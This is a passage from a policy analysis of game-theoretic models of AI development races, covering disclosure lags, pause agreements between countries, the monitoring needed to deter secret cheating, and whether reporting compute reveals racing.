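Even when both firms would prefer to pace, they may still race. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can avoid the danger for a while by slowing to the speed of safety. Doing so reduces the growth of its own profits by (1 − *g*)*α*, while the rival's progress hurts it either way. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if *h* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. When *h* is between the two levels, pacing and racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing course alone. When *h* is above the higher level, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

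In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag *L* between the completion of an internal model and its release, when rivals first learn of it. Each firm can promise to pace as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and to race if it ever sees its rival racing. But a firm that races secretly goes undetected for a time *L*, and by then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that its rival cannot close.

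If the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the lag is. If it is intermediate, pacing survives when the lag is below some limit. If it is high, pacing can survive any lag, because even a secret lead isn't worth the danger of racing. The limits below use one of Fudenberg and Koh's sets of parameters (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5) and a constant hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
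|---|---|
| 0.4 | None, firms prefer to race |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the relative lengths of the lags are meaningful. When the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9, firms can tolerate a lag about seven times as long. Disclosure changes the outcome only in the middle rows, because firms in the first row race even when they can see everything, and those in the last row can pace even when they see nothing.

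Faster disclosure does not guarantee pacing even in the middle rows, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag. If each firm expects the other to race, both will race, with or without a regulator's reports.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. The hidden fact is again capability, so the evaluator would have to test the AI models, not just count chips. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that an AI model poses no danger until its release. If unreleased models can cause harm too, a firm that races in secret puts everyone at risk sooner than they assume, which makes prompt disclosure more valuable.

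This result counts against delaying publication to protect commercial plans. A regulator that publishes every figure a year late adds a year to the time in which a firm could race without its rivals knowing. The regulator could avoid this by keeping the figures confidential and promptly announcing whether every firm is within an agreed limit. Rivals would learn what they need to know about each other's restraint and much less about each other's plans, but they would have to trust the regulator.

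### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Some proposals would have firms stop developing the technology altogether. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology and ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm wants to know whether the other is still advancing, so the hidden information in this model is about conduct.

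If firms can see at once when a rival stops development, they coordinate fairly well. The first firm to stop knows that its rival will notice and will want to stop too once the technology is dangerous enough. Competition still pushes the technology further than a monopolist would, but only up to a definite limit.

Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In one of their examples, stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never notices gets 0.74. If the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, racing forever is still an equilibrium, even though both firms would do far better by stopping together. The firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates, and the rival's response comes too late to make up for this.

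With faster detection, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping. Each firm still wants the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the ceiling for a while. Under some further conditions, faster detection brings the expected overshoot close to zero.

Faster detection can also backfire when firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's rival may be a type that never stops. The firm can then either stop at an agreed date or keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Faster detection makes waiting for confirmation more attractive, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

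With the same parameters and only an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, it is an equilibrium for both firms to stop immediately when the average delay is between about 2.3 and 4 units. If the delay falls below 2.3, that equilibrium disappears and both firms race until disaster. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm when rivals are very distrustful, although 8 percent reflects extreme distrust and the thresholds would change with other parameters.

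### How long a pause can last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, an agreement between countries to pause AI development. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI systems reach the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute and let inspectors count chips and audit data centres. All training would take place in audited clusters.

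Gan examines how long two countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily. Both stop capability research, but one might resume in secret, so the hidden fact is again conduct. Compute also matters because it determines how quickly a country that cheats can catch up with the other.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. The later the cheating starts, the less time the other country has to discover it and respond.

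Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time. Cheating does not pay if the chance *q* of timely discovery satisfies

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* ≤ 2.5,

which requires *q* of at least 32 percent. To reach that chance within 12 months, monitoring has to be intense enough to discover a violation at a rate of 0.032 a month. If the window is only 5.7 months, the rate has to be 0.067. At the monitoring costs Gan assumes, neither country would pay for more than 0.056, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Monitoring at half the cost would extend this to 31.8 months, which is still well short of Plan A's five years.

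Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values behind these payoffs, so the exact dates mean little. The direction of change is more reliable. If capability stays the same while compute grows, the same violation takes less time, and inspections that were adequate at first become inadequate. A pause that also limited new chips would slow this.

Accurate capacity figures matter here because a follower's compute affects how quickly it can catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If it successfully understated its compute, its rival could expect a year's warning and get little more than four months. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheats despite a 32 percent chance of discovery still succeeds 68 percent of the time.

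### The White House Accord and the speed of development

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not require companies to publish the audits, and it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

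*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that the accord will not slow development. Its model follows three laboratories through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that chose the best single pace for all three.

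Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project scenario, which he also used in his model of safety research, and again assumed a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. He kept the assumption that laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would choose that share. The model calculates the 69 months from these and other assumptions.

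Laboratories race because each counts only part of the cost of speed. In the model, another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of about

0.0025 + 0.005 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083.

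The second term arises because each laboratory ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. The third term, by far the largest, reflects the better chance of winning the market by arriving early. Under a common rule, all three laboratories arrive together, so none gains an advantage from speed.

The common rule cuts capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. Few governments or companies would accept such a drastic rule. If the rule may lengthen the takeoff by no more than 12 months, capability research falls to 7.7 percent of compute, the takeoff takes 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

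The 69-month figure also depends heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the best common rule allows 0.72 percent of compute for capability research. By the model's formulas, that gives a takeoff of about 48 months.

The accord leaves each laboratory free to choose how much compute goes to capability research, so the reward for speed does not change. Audits could still reduce the danger by making laboratories take more care. If audits raised the share of compute used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent at every laboratory, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the laboratories would feel safer and put 75 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50. The same safety effort under a common rule would reduce the probability to about 4 percent.

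A laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule would. If one laboratory cut its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57 percent.

Gan's conclusion about the accord follows almost directly from the assumption that every laboratory already knows the danger. The model contains no hidden information, so an audit has nothing to reveal. In reality a laboratory may misjudge the risk. Suppose laboratories spent half their compute on capability research because they thought the probability of catastrophe was 25 percent, and an audit convinced them it was 75 percent. By Gan's figures, they would then cut that share to between 0.33 and 3.1 percent, even without a rule requiring it. An audit that convinced them the danger was smaller would have the opposite effect.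 Disclosure can therefore give firms a reason to slow down if it changes what they believe about the danger to themselves. But the reports have to be about their AI models, because a count of chips would not change anyone's estimate of that danger very much.

Gan also finds that racing would stop if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, because no one could then get ahead. This is much more radical than reporting compute, and it would also give the research to foreign rivals. Gan treats monitoring of how much compute goes to safety as a separate policy, since monitoring makes no research public.

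A common rule on the pace of development would raise legal questions, because competitors that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Gan thinks the law can distinguish safety and pacing standards from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

### From capability to compute

In each of these models, the hidden fact is something other than the amount of compute. The table shows what that fact is and what an accurate capacity figure could add.

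| Model | Hidden fact | What a capacity figure could add |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Capability | A rough idea of who is ahead |
| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Capability | A rough idea of how far apart rivals are |
| Song and Zhao | Capability (a research success) | Almost nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh on pacing | Capability, until release | Early warning of a build-up |
| Fudenberg and Koh on stopping | Conduct | Little, since a firm can stop research and keep its chips |
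| Gan on a pause between countries | Conduct | An estimate of how fast a cheat could catch up |
| Gan on racing laboratories | Nothing | No sign of whether laboratories are racing |

Observing compute rather than capability could let rivals or a regulator learn of a build-up before the model exists, because a firm has to order chips and connect power before it can train a larger model. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this would shorten the lag for a firm that needs new chips to race, but not for one that already has enough.

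In Gan's model of racing laboratories, a laboratory would declare exactly the same chips whether it races or follows the common rule. Research speed grows with the square root of the compute spent on research, so at the same level of capability, a laboratory that uses 50 percent of its chips for research advances about 29 times as fast as one that uses 0.06 percent. For the same reason, a firm with four times as many research chips as its rival advances only twice as fast, so rivals that compare chip counts may overestimate the difference in their speeds.

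To enforce a limit on speed, a regulator would therefore need an account of how firms use their chips, and a mild limit would be much easier to check than a strict one. Under Gan's strictest rule, a laboratory with 100,000 chips could use only 60 for capability research. If compute accounting left 3 percent of the fleet unexplained, the laboratory could secretly use another 3,000 and finish in about 37 months instead of 69. Under the milder rule, it could openly use 7,700 chips, and the same 3,000 would shorten the work only from 30 months to about 28.
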